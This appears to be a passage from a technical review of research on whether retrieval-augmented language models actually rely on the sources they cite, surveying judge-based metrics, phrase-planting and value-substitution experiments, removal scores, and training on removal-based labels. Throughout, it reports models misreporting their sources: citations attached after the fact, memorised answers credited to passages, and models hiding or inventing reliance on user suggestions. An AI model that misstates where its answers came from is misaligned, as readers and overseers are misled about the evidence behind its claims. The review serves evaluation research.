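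The corrected figure is still uncertain. If people label 50 supported and 50 unsupported sentences, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 69% in this example, however many sentences the judge scores. The uncorrected 67% falls inside that interval. Four times as many labels would halve the interval's width. Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the labelling between supported and unsupported sentences to make the interval as narrow as possible.

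A poor judge makes the problem worse, because the correction then divides by a small number, which magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in this case. It also notes that reusing one calibration set for several models assumes that the judge errs equally often on each of them. That assumption would fail if the judge favoured models from its own family.

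*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests five judges on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| OpenScholar's judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
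| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

They then ran the judges on the same cited answers from AI research systems. The share of citations that the judges called unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The stricter judges also accepted some citations that the more lenient ones flagged. In a comparison of three of the judges, 60–80% of the citations that one flagged were accepted by another.

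The correction doesn't work for these figures. DeBERTa-NLI accepted at least 82% of the citations in the answers, but with a sensitivity of 0.25 it should have accepted no more than about 25%, even if every citation was good. For an acceptance rate of 84%, the formula gives a true share of 368%. The judge's error rates on the labelled pairs clearly don't apply to the answers, so they can't show how much of the 3–18% range is false alarms, although Goo and colleagues use them to argue that much of it is.

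In another test that showed the same problem, they set a cut-off on AttrScore's output that caught 90% of unsupported citations in a calibration set, where the bad citations pointed to unrelated parts of the same paper. The same cut-off caught only 37% of claims that people had labelled as unsupported by a passage on the right topic. Recalibrating on bad citations like those the system produces restores the 90%, but people must first label the new calibration set and then review more flagged citations.

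## Testing reliance by changing what a passage says

Even a judge that never made a mistake about whether a cited passage supports a claim couldn't tell whether the model had used that passage. To test this, researchers have to change what the model reads and see how its output changes. The experiments build on the definition in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), under which a citation is faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the claim and had a causal effect on it.

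A post-rationalised citation points to a passage that supports the answer but had no causal effect on it. No measure based on support or human labels will penalise such a citation, because the passage states the same fact as the answer and people looking for evidence would probably choose it too. Precision, recall and F1 can all be 1.00, whether citations are scored by support or by human labels.

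A model that cites more honestly could score lower on citation recall. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model should either leave a remembered fact uncited or give "model memory" as its source. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, each sentence that did either would lower the model's recall.

Nobody can observe the causal effect directly, so the definition comes with two consequences that an experiment might check. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach the same answer another way, such as from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citations shouldn't change as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested the second consequence and left the first for later work, because a change in how the model reaches its answer isn't visible from outside the model.

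### Planting a phrase in another document

The experiment used Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The model received real users' questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. The researchers took a phrase that carried a citation in the model's answer, usually about four tokens long, and appended it to a different passage. They then asked the question again and counted how often the model cited the altered passage for that phrase. They excluded cases where the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer.

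| Document that received the phrase | Questions | Phrase reappeared | Altered document cited | Share of answers where phrase reappeared | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The published rates are in the fifth column. The figures in the last column are minimums, because the model may also have cited altered documents in the answers the researchers left out.

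The highest figure, 57%, is the share of deliberately altered documents that one model cited, in the condition where it did so most often. Later work sometimes treats this figure as a general rate. For example, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalised.

It's also doubtful that the experiment shows post-rationalisation. In one case, the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model answered that Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films and cited the Nixon passage, along with two documents it had cited before the change. The Nixon citation is wrong, but the model may have read the answer in the other two documents and then cited every document that contained the name. Command-R+ cited an average of three of its five documents before the researchers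 altered any, so over-citation by word matching explains the result at least as well as answering from memory does. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't test where the answer came from.

The higher rates for relevant documents are also hard to interpret, because a passage about the *Rocky* films may come close to stating the answer once "Carl Weathers" is added. To check this, the researchers gave the model only the altered document. In the relevant but uncited condition, the model produced the original phrase in 21% of cases, compared with 41% when it had the documents it originally cited. The researchers conclude that most altered documents didn't contain the claim. That is probably right, but 21% is about half the rate for genuine sources, so some of the 57% may be citations to a document that had become real evidence.

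An ordinary support check would catch the Nixon citation. The result is still worrying, because if a few matching words can lead a model to cite the wrong document, they can also lead it to cite the right one without having used it, and a support check wouldn't catch that.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite a planted phrase only by dropping the original citation. In one answer, the model cited an article about Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. When the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman TV episode, the model cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there.

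With relevant but uncited passages, this happened for 14.0% of claims (52 of 371) on the question dataset that Wallat and colleagues had used. The rates were 14.8% and 9.1% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on web text. Without planted words, the rate is zero by design, because the model would receive its original input and repeat its original answer.

The drop from 57% to 14% has several possible causes, including the different model and the limit of one citation per sentence. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every claim, even if the phrase didn't reappear. Counting that way lowers the Command-R+ figure to about 39%, so it explains only part of the gap. They also tested three search agents trained from the same 7B model by rewarding correct answers. None did detectably better, and one did slightly worse on the web text.

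Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model may move its citation to the altered passage because it is following instructions. The prompt told the model to answer using only the passages, and the altered passage now contained words from the claim. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

### How one model decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* offers evidence of a similar shortcut inside Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They then used activation patching, which means copying internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) from one run into the other. After each change, they measured how much more likely the model was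 to write an opening bracket, which would start a citation, than a full stop.

The score for each patch is the share of the difference between the two runs that it restores:

Score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. A score of 1 means copying the activation fully restored the citation, and 0 means it had no effect.

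An early layer marked "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried that signal to the same word in the question. Although the question's text was identical in both runs, swapping the activation at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. Many other components contributed. Disrupting a single one could remove more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single one typically recovered only 10–30%. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", wasn't among the most influential. It should probably have mattered more if the model cited a document because it had found the answer there.

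The researchers could also add or remove citations by strengthening or weakening these components. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them by 40% removed 9 of 13 spurious ones. On 6,808 harder questions that needed several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right set from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components affect whether the model cites something, but they do little to make it choose the right documents.

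This is good evidence of a shortcut in simple cases, but the test made the shortcut unusually effective. The irrelevant documents were sentences of the same kind about other subjects, so matching the subject was enough to identify the relevant one. An irrelevant sentence about Uganda's population would have made the test harder. The study also covers only one small model, and the researchers didn't trace how that model produced its answers, so they can't show that answering and citing are separate processes.

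### Replacing a value in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the other consequence of the definition by changing the information that the answer needs. They call their method counterfactual value substitution:

1. Find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
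3. Ask the same question again.
4. If the new answer gives the false value, count it as coming from the passages. If it gives the original value, count it as coming from memory. Discard the case if it gives neither.

They also discard questions that contain the value. When the passages gave 1967 as the release year of the first iPhone, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it was released on June 29, 1967. But when the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model wrote 1037, the original value, and cited two of the passages.

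The main test used 800 factual questions per model, with five passages each.

| Model | Answers that kept the original value | Rate | Share of those with a citation | Share with a citation when the answer followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
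| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models attached citations to answers from memory about as often as to answers from the passages, so a reader can't tell from the presence of a citation where an answer came from. The two smallest models often didn't use the citation format at all.

Larger Qwen models generally kept the original value more often, but that doesn't mean they misreport their sources more often. In 140 cases, the 14B model gave the false value from the passages, added the value it had learned in training, and warned that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate of keeping the original value to 20.0%, although warning the reader about a suspicious source is arguably the best response.

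The results also depend on how thoroughly the researchers remove the original value. Their first version edited the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year after its text was changed to 2029. Fixing this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Other clues can remain even in the corrected version. For instance, if a passage includes someone's birth year and age at an event, a model can work out the event's original date.

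A similar effect may explain six of the 35 answers in which Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value. The model couldn't produce those six values when given no passages, so either the edited passages still contained a clue or other details in them helped the model recall the fact.

### How the size of the edit changes the rate

The researchers repeated the test on two models with smaller and larger changes to the dates.

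| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B kept the original | Qwen2.5-14B kept the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years (main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The models' answers before the edit were the same in all three tests, so their source can't have changed, and the increase must come from how the models reacted to the edit. On the 7B model, most of the claims that kept their original value after the largest change would probably have changed to match a smaller one. Abbas and colleagues accept that the test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and think the smallest edits come closest to testing where an answer came from.

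Earlier work found the same pattern in different models. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, altered the answers in documents for 1,294 questions and tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The further an altered value was from the correct one, the less often the models adopted it. One question was about the maximum daily dose of a drug, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

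The test can therefore misclassify the original answer in either direction. A model may have used the passage at first and turned to memory only when the edited version looked wrong. Wallat and colleagues' first condition explicitly allows this, but the test still counts the original answer as remembered. A model may also have answered from memory before deferring to the edited passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of its claims, and it followed the edit on 191 of them. Its memory and the passages agreed on those claims before the edit, so the test can't show which one it used.

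The range of 1.2% to 15.7% is the share of answers in which the model followed its memory instead of a passage that the researchers had changed to contradict it. It isn't an estimate of how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised. That share could be much higher, since memory and the retrieved passages usually agree. The rate also depends on the prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 5.4% with no example answers to 12.6% with four.

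Newer models don't seem more likely to keep the original answer when a passage is edited. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) rewrote a key fact in passages for 300 questions and had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer from the edited text. The models gave only the original value in 1.3–3.3% of all answers, but many of the other answers were refusals or avoided the fact. Among answers that gave only one of the two values, the rates were 6.1% for GPT-5.4, 5.4% for Grok and 2.7% for Gemini. Some questions concerned recent events that the models may not have known about, so these figures don't establish how the rate changes with a model's ability.

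### Whether support checks can detect remembered answers

Abbas and colleagues claim that support checks inherently cannot detect answers that come from memory. They scored each answer with an NLI model and tested whether the scores separated answers that kept the original value from answers that used the edited one. The AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, never distinguishable from chance, and three other NLI models did little better. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check passes.

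That explanation can't account for this result, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 remembered answers cited a passage containing the value they stated, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers that followed the edit. A program that only checked whether the value appeared in the cited passage would have an AUROC of about 0.98. The NLI model was a weak verifier, with an AUROC of 0.53. On average, it gave higher support scores to the remembered answers (0.33), which their cited passages contradicted, than to the answers that followed the edit (0.21).

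Word overlap can mislead NLI models, which may make them miss a changed year, since the change leaves nearly all the matching words in place. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) traced 29% of a sample of one classifier's errors to word overlap, which could lead it to find entailment between unrelated sentences. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that an NLI model gave a high entailment score to the meaningless fragment "Bar is at". *NumPert* (2025) reports that models also make errors when verifying claims whose numbers have been altered.

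Better judges notice this kind of contradiction. Selvam and Ghosh had the same three models judge each answer against the original passages, without telling them about the edits. When an answer had adopted the false value and so contradicted the original passage, the judges flagged it 84.6% of the time.

The structural argument does hold for unedited text, where the cited passage supports the remembered claim. Selvam and Ghosh's data contain a small example. Fourteen answers kept the original value even though the models had read edited passages. When the judges checked these answers against the unedited passages, none of their 42 verdicts flagged an error. The unedited passages did support the answers, so correct verdicts couldn't show that the answers came from memory.

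Researchers could test this on a larger scale by using the edits to label each claim, then running a good support judge on the original answers and passages. Abbas and colleagues report scores only for the edited text.

They also looked for signs of memory in the model's probabilities. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. One had an average AUROC of 0.79, but this fell to 0.65 on claims that were already in Qwen2.5-7B's memory. Even for the model where the signal worked best, no more than 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The researchers conclude that the signal detects what is in a model's memory rather than what the model used.

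### Swapping the legal authority

Lawyers cite a statute or precedent to justify a decision, so a model's legal reasoning should depend on the authority it names. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using samples of 30 cases. They kept the facts the same and changed the authority, for example by asking whether a case violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture.

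The models named the right authority in 66.7–100% of their explanations, which is unsurprising because the prompt told them to name it and the question often mentioned it. Their verdicts changed much less consistently.

| Type of case | What the researchers changed | Verdict changed | Verdict changed when it should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Article in the question | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
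| US Supreme Court | Area of law in the question | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Obligation in the question | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| US precedents | Name of the cited case | 0.0–21.7% | |

The third column is hard to interpret because a new article changes the question but can leave the right answer the same. The last column avoids this problem by including only cases where the right verdicts differ. However, it covers fewer models and has only 10 to 12 cases per model for the confidentiality agreements.

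A model that always used the article would still score below 100% in that column, because it would sometimes apply the law incorrectly. If it judged each article correctly 80% of the time and its errors were independent, its verdict would change in 68% of these cases (those where both judgments were right or both were wrong). Llama-3.1-8B was right on 69% of the main human-rights questions, which implies a rate of about 57%. Its verdict changed in 53%, so its errors could account for nearly all of the shortfall. Qwen3-8B was right on 89%, which implies about 80%, but its verdict changed in only 48%. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures come from a different sample, but Qwen3-8B does seem to have relied too little on the article.

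Some of the verdict changes may have had little to do with the law. Rewording the human-rights question without changing its meaning altered 14–23% of verdicts. For two of the five models tested, replacing the article with a meaningless placeholder altered more verdicts than replacing it with a real article.

The precedent test avoids changing the question. Each excerpt cited an earlier case, and the model had to choose which of five legal rulings the excerpt relied on. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the earlier case's name with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else. Qwen3-8B never changed its answer, and the most sensitive model changed its answer in 21.7% of cases. But the rest of the excerpt often contains enough information to identify the ruling, so a lawyer who couldn't see the name might well choose the same one.

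## Scoring stated reliance against the effect of removing a source

A citation suggests that the model used the passage. To test this, researchers can delete the passage rather than edit it, run the model again and see whether the output changes. They can then score the citation against that result, as overlap scores compare citations with human labels, but nobody has to read the passage or decide whether it is good evidence.

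### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

ERASER, by DeYoung and colleagues, includes two removal scores alongside its overlap scores. The removal scores use the text r that a method highlights in a document x, and the probability m(x)ⱼ that the model gives to its predicted label j.

- Comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ, the fall in probability when the model sees everything except r.
- Sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ, the fall when the model sees only r.

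Suppose a model gives a 0.90 probability that a film review is positive. Without the highlighted text the probability is 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. With only the highlighted text it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good results. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better, because it means the highlights were nearly enough on their own. Comprehensiveness is negative if removing the highlights makes the model more confident.

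For methods that rank tokens instead of highlighting a fixed set, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the resulting falls in the model's predicted probability. The table shows the results on CoS-E, the dataset of common-sense questions. AUPRC measures how well each ranking matches human highlights.

| Ranking method | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
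|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| Gradients | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| Random | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |

LIME's token ranking matched human judgments less well than a random ranking did, but deleting its top tokens affected the model most. Attention matched human judgments best, yet deleting its top tokens affected the model little more than deleting random ones. The pattern was similar on other datasets. Attention had the best AUPRC on five of the seven, and LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six. LIME has an advantage on the removal scores because it ranks tokens by altering the input many times and measuring how the prediction changes. Even so, how well a method matched human judgments was a poor guide to whether it had found the tokens the model used.

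### From one removal to many

Leave-one-out applies the same idea to each part of the input separately. If â is the model's answer to input x, the score of unit j is:

dⱼ = p(â | x) − p(â | x without unit j)

Cheng and colleagues trained Jevidence on these scores for 44,747 questions. Leave-one-out needs an extra run for every unit, and in their test it took 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds it up by measuring the effects on a smaller model, but the smaller that model is, the less its scores match those of the original model.

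Leave-one-out also misses anything that shows up only when several units are gone. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sources at once:

1. Pick a random subset of the sources to keep, and repeat this, for example, 32 times.
2. For each subset, compute the probability p that the model would write its original response.
3. Convert p to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)). A logit can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability limited to between 0 and 1.
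4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources were present. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. Each source's weight is its score.

The passages about Germany's capital show how the two methods differ. Passages 1 and 2 both identify Berlin as the capital, and passage 3 is about nightlife. Suppose the model doesn't know the capital from training.

| Passages kept | Probability of "Berlin" | Logit |
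|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 3 only | 0.10 | −2.2 |

Removing passage 3 as well changes nothing, so the other four combinations repeat these values. Leave-one-out gives every passage a score of zero because no single deletion lowers the probability. Across all eight combinations, the average logit is 2.2 when passage 1 is present and 0 when it is absent, so an ordinary linear fit gives passage 1 a weight of 2.2. Passage 2 gets the same weight, and passage 3 gets zero. Without passage 2 in the prompt, passage 1 would have a weight of 4.4, so the two copies split the score. The fit is also imperfect because a sum of weights can't represent the fact that either copy is enough. It predicts a logit of −1.1 when both copies are missing, but the true value is −2.2.

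The linear model worked well on real text, mainly because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random removals were enough to fit the model, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that 32 removals matched or beat the alternatives on three datasets with two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini.

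They also point out that removal can identify a source that the model misread, as in the bridge example, where "spring 1911" became "April 1911". Someone correcting the error needs to see that passage.

### Making labels by deletion, and its side effects

In *DocAttriBench*, De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) used removal to label the evidence for about 296,000 questions about document pages. They covered each text block, table or picture in turn and measured how far the average log-probability of the answer's tokens fell. They labeled the item that caused the largest fall as the evidence. They dropped questions where the largest fall was under 0.1 or the second-largest was too close to it.

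Three annotators marked the evidence for 100 questions from each source dataset. With the largest labelling model tested, the automatic choice matched a human choice on 58–91% of questions, depending on the dataset, and on 88–97% of those that passed the filter. Removal can therefore produce labels that people would mostly accept, but the filter excludes many of the hard cases, probably including facts stated twice on a page.

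Covering part of a page can also affect the model for reasons unrelated to evidence. In a separate check, covering the labelled evidence lowered the average log-probability by 0.914, while covering a random region lowered it by 0.232, about a quarter as much. On slides, covering a random region had about half the effect of covering the evidence. Some random regions may have contained useful context, such as a heading, so disruption may not account for their whole effect. But without a similar comparison, a removal test will overstate the influence of some passages.

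*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) tests whether agents that search a graph of linked text rely on the sources they cite. One condition removes everything the agent cited, and another removes the same number of uncited items that the agent could plausibly have retrieved. The study counts only the difference in accuracy between the two conditions as evidence that the citations mattered.

### A perfect citation score with uncited influence

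In the question about the nationality of Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood, the citations matched the benchmark's list exactly, for an F1 of 1.0. Faizan and Alharthi deleted each of the ten retrieved documents in turn, generated the answer again and scored each document's influence as:

0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the set of citations

Both changes are Jaccard distances, so the score runs from 0 to 1. A document counted as "influential" if its score reached a cut-off, normally the median score for the question. Seven of the eight uncited documents reached it, but only one of the two cited documents did. Faizan and Alharthi describe the other cited document's influence as weak.

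This is a single case, with a mean influence score of 0.97. If that is the mean over all ten documents, none scored below about 0.65, so deleting even the "weak" cited document changed the output a great deal. On average, the new answers must have shared hardly any words with the original. But a reworded answer can score as high as one that reaches a different conclusion, so the seven uncited documents may have affected only the wording.

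There is also no rate for the full benchmark. The researchers turned off source removal for that run because it would have needed about eleven generations per question. They used a model with only 3 billion parameters.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) has a larger sample of 1,303 removals. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompts of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model and compared the change in its forecast with the change in its written reasoning. They also reran the original prompts to measure how much the reasoning varied by chance. The two changes were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.215, so the model's reasoning is a poor guide to how much an article moved the forecast. But this experiment measures how much the text changed, and reasoning can change a lot without naming the article responsible.

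### Asking models what they relied on

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) scored models' explicit statements about what information they relied on. Models answered short factual questions that came with a piece of outside information, such as a user saying "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Each response had to end with a line that named any information the answer depended on, or read "none".

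For each piece of information s, the researchers know which answer it points to. The model answers once with s in the prompt and four times without it.

- s is influential if the model gives the suggested answer with s present, and at most one of the four answers without s matches it.
- s is non-influential if the model gives a different answer with s present, or if at least three of the four answers without s match the suggestion.
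- If the model gives the suggested answer with s present and exactly two of the four match, s goes unscored. This happened for 1–6% of user suggestions.

The model can make two kinds of error. An omission is a failure to name a source that influenced the answer. In one example, a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. The model had answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times without the suggestion, but with it the model answered "J.R. Ewing" and wrote that it had relied on nothing. A false attribution is naming a source that made no difference. In another example, a user correctly suggested that Monopoly has 32 houses, and the model credited the user, although it had answered 32 all four times without the suggestion.

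An LLM judge decided which answers matched and which sources each statement named. It agreed well with two human annotators (kappas from 0.78 to 0.98), but it made mistakes that affected the labels, such as treating "rain" and "raindrops" as different answers.

### Why the score is balanced accuracy

Zhou and colleagues combine the two kinds of error into one score:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential sources that the model names + share of non-influential sources that it doesn't name)

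F1 would be a poor choice here because it depends heavily on the share q of sources that are influential. A model that always names the source has a recall of 1 and a precision of q, so its F1 is 2q / (1 + q).

| Influential sources | F1 if the model always names the source | Accuracy if it never does | Balanced accuracy of either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

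The problem matters in practice because some models are much easier to sway than others. On one set of 500 questions, user suggestions influenced the answer in 15% of scored cases for Qwen3-14B, 21% for Qwen3-8B and 54% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. If these models always stated that they relied on the user, their F1 scores would be 0.26, 0.35 and 0.70, though their statements would be equally uninformative.

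Readers want to know how often a named source affected the answer, and balanced accuracy doesn't measure this. On the study's largest question set, GPT-5.5 named 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of non-influential ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66. But only about 8% of the suggestions were influential, so when GPT-5.5 said it had relied on the user, the suggestion had changed its answer only about one time in six.

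### Results for current models

That question set has 1,708 questions, each asked once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. Eleven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 0.50 and 0.66. These are six of them.

| Model | Influential suggestions named | Non-influential suggestions named | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
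| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most models nearly always answered "none". GPT-5 mini named the user most of the time, whether or not the suggestion mattered. The models rarely disclosed the influence elsewhere in their responses either. Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in October 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

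Scores were high for at least one kind of source. When the system prompt contained an answer key, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the key in 92% of influential cases and in none of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.96. It named only 8% of influential user suggestions. The model can evidently report reliance in some settings, so its failure to name suggestions may have more to do with what it treats as worth disclosing.

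### Training on removal-based labels

Zhou and colleagues then used the removal results to train the models, a method they call CREDIT. Each model answered training questions that came with user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results or another AI's answers. The researchers rewrote only the final line of each response to match the removal result, then fine-tuned the model on its own corrected responses. For Qwen3-8B, this produced 27,498 training examples without human labelling.

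The table gives balanced accuracy on user suggestions. The last column includes only answers that agreed with the suggestion.

| Model | 105 trivia questions, before | 105 trivia questions, after | 1,708 questions, after | 1,708 questions, after, agreeing answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
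| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The commercial models answered the larger set, so the fair comparison is between their 0.50–0.66 and the 0.79–0.81 on that set, although the 0.85–0.90 on trivia will probably be the best-known figures. The labels were clearly responsible for the gain, because Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50 when the researchers shuffled them among the training examples. When the researchers instead trained the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, balanced accuracy rose to 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final line.

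The last column, which covers only answers that agree with the user's suggestion, matters most. By definition, a suggestion can be influential only if the answer agrees with it, so a rule that names the user whenever the two match scores 0.76–0.89 overall. On the larger set, this rule beats both DeepSeek models after training, even though it gives readers no information they can't already see. Among agreeing answers, the rule scores exactly 0.50 and the trained models score 0.69–0.75, which shows that they learned something beyond it. But the best commercial model, GPT-5.5, scores 0.66 on this measure, so the advantage of training is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

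### Retrieved passages and new kinds of source

Of these sources, retrieved passages are the most like ordinary citations. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 200 science questions from FaithEval, a benchmark whose passages argue for a wrong answer and are longer and more varied than those used in training. Before training, the model named the passage in 98% of influential cases and 65% of non-influential ones. After training, it did so in 86–92% and 21–38% respectively across three runs, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84. Accuracy improved because the model named the passage less often when it made no difference. A test with more realistic retrieved documents had only five to eight influential cases, too few for a useful score.

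Training carried over only partly to kinds of source the model hadn't seen. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when the answer appeared in a tag attached to the question, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when the user claimed to be an expert. With different wording, the gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. For notes in the system prompt, balanced accuracy barely rose, from 0.62 to 0.63.

Training on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score on search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to name either the user or no source. When the prompt contained two sources with conflicting answers and another AI's answer was the influential one, the fully trained Qwen models named it in only 8–9% of cases.

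### What a removal label leaves out

A source that reinforces an answer the model would give anyway counts as non-influential, even though the model may have used it in the response under test. In one case, a model didn't recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" in a question and wrote in its reasoning that it would go with the search result. It gave the same answer three times out of four without the search result, so the source was labelled "non-influential" and the model's plausible statement of reliance was counted as a false attribution. A source also counts as non-influential if it prompts the model to correct the source's error, because the final answer doesn't match the source.

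Like other removal tests, this one misses a model's dependence on a source when there are copies of it. It also misses sources that matter only in combination. Detecting these dependencies requires rerunning the model without each combination of sources. Even with only two conflicting sources, this study required eight extra generations per answer.

When a source can be deleted, rerunning the model without it is a more reliable test of reliance than asking the model. A single extra run without the suggestion reproduced the study's labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although that figure is optimistic because the run was one of the four used to produce the labels. Deletion isn't always possible, because a search result in the middle of an agent's work may have shaped every later step, and someone reading a finished answer usually can't rerun the model.

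Evaluators using this method also need to know in advance which answer each source points to. That is easy when they write the suggestion themselves, but harder for a cited explanation, which has several sentences and draws on passages that may each contribute a date, a name or a qualification. Zhou and colleagues list testing on open-ended answers as future work. An evaluator would first have to work out what each passage claims, then decide whether each sentence still makes the same claim when written without that passage.
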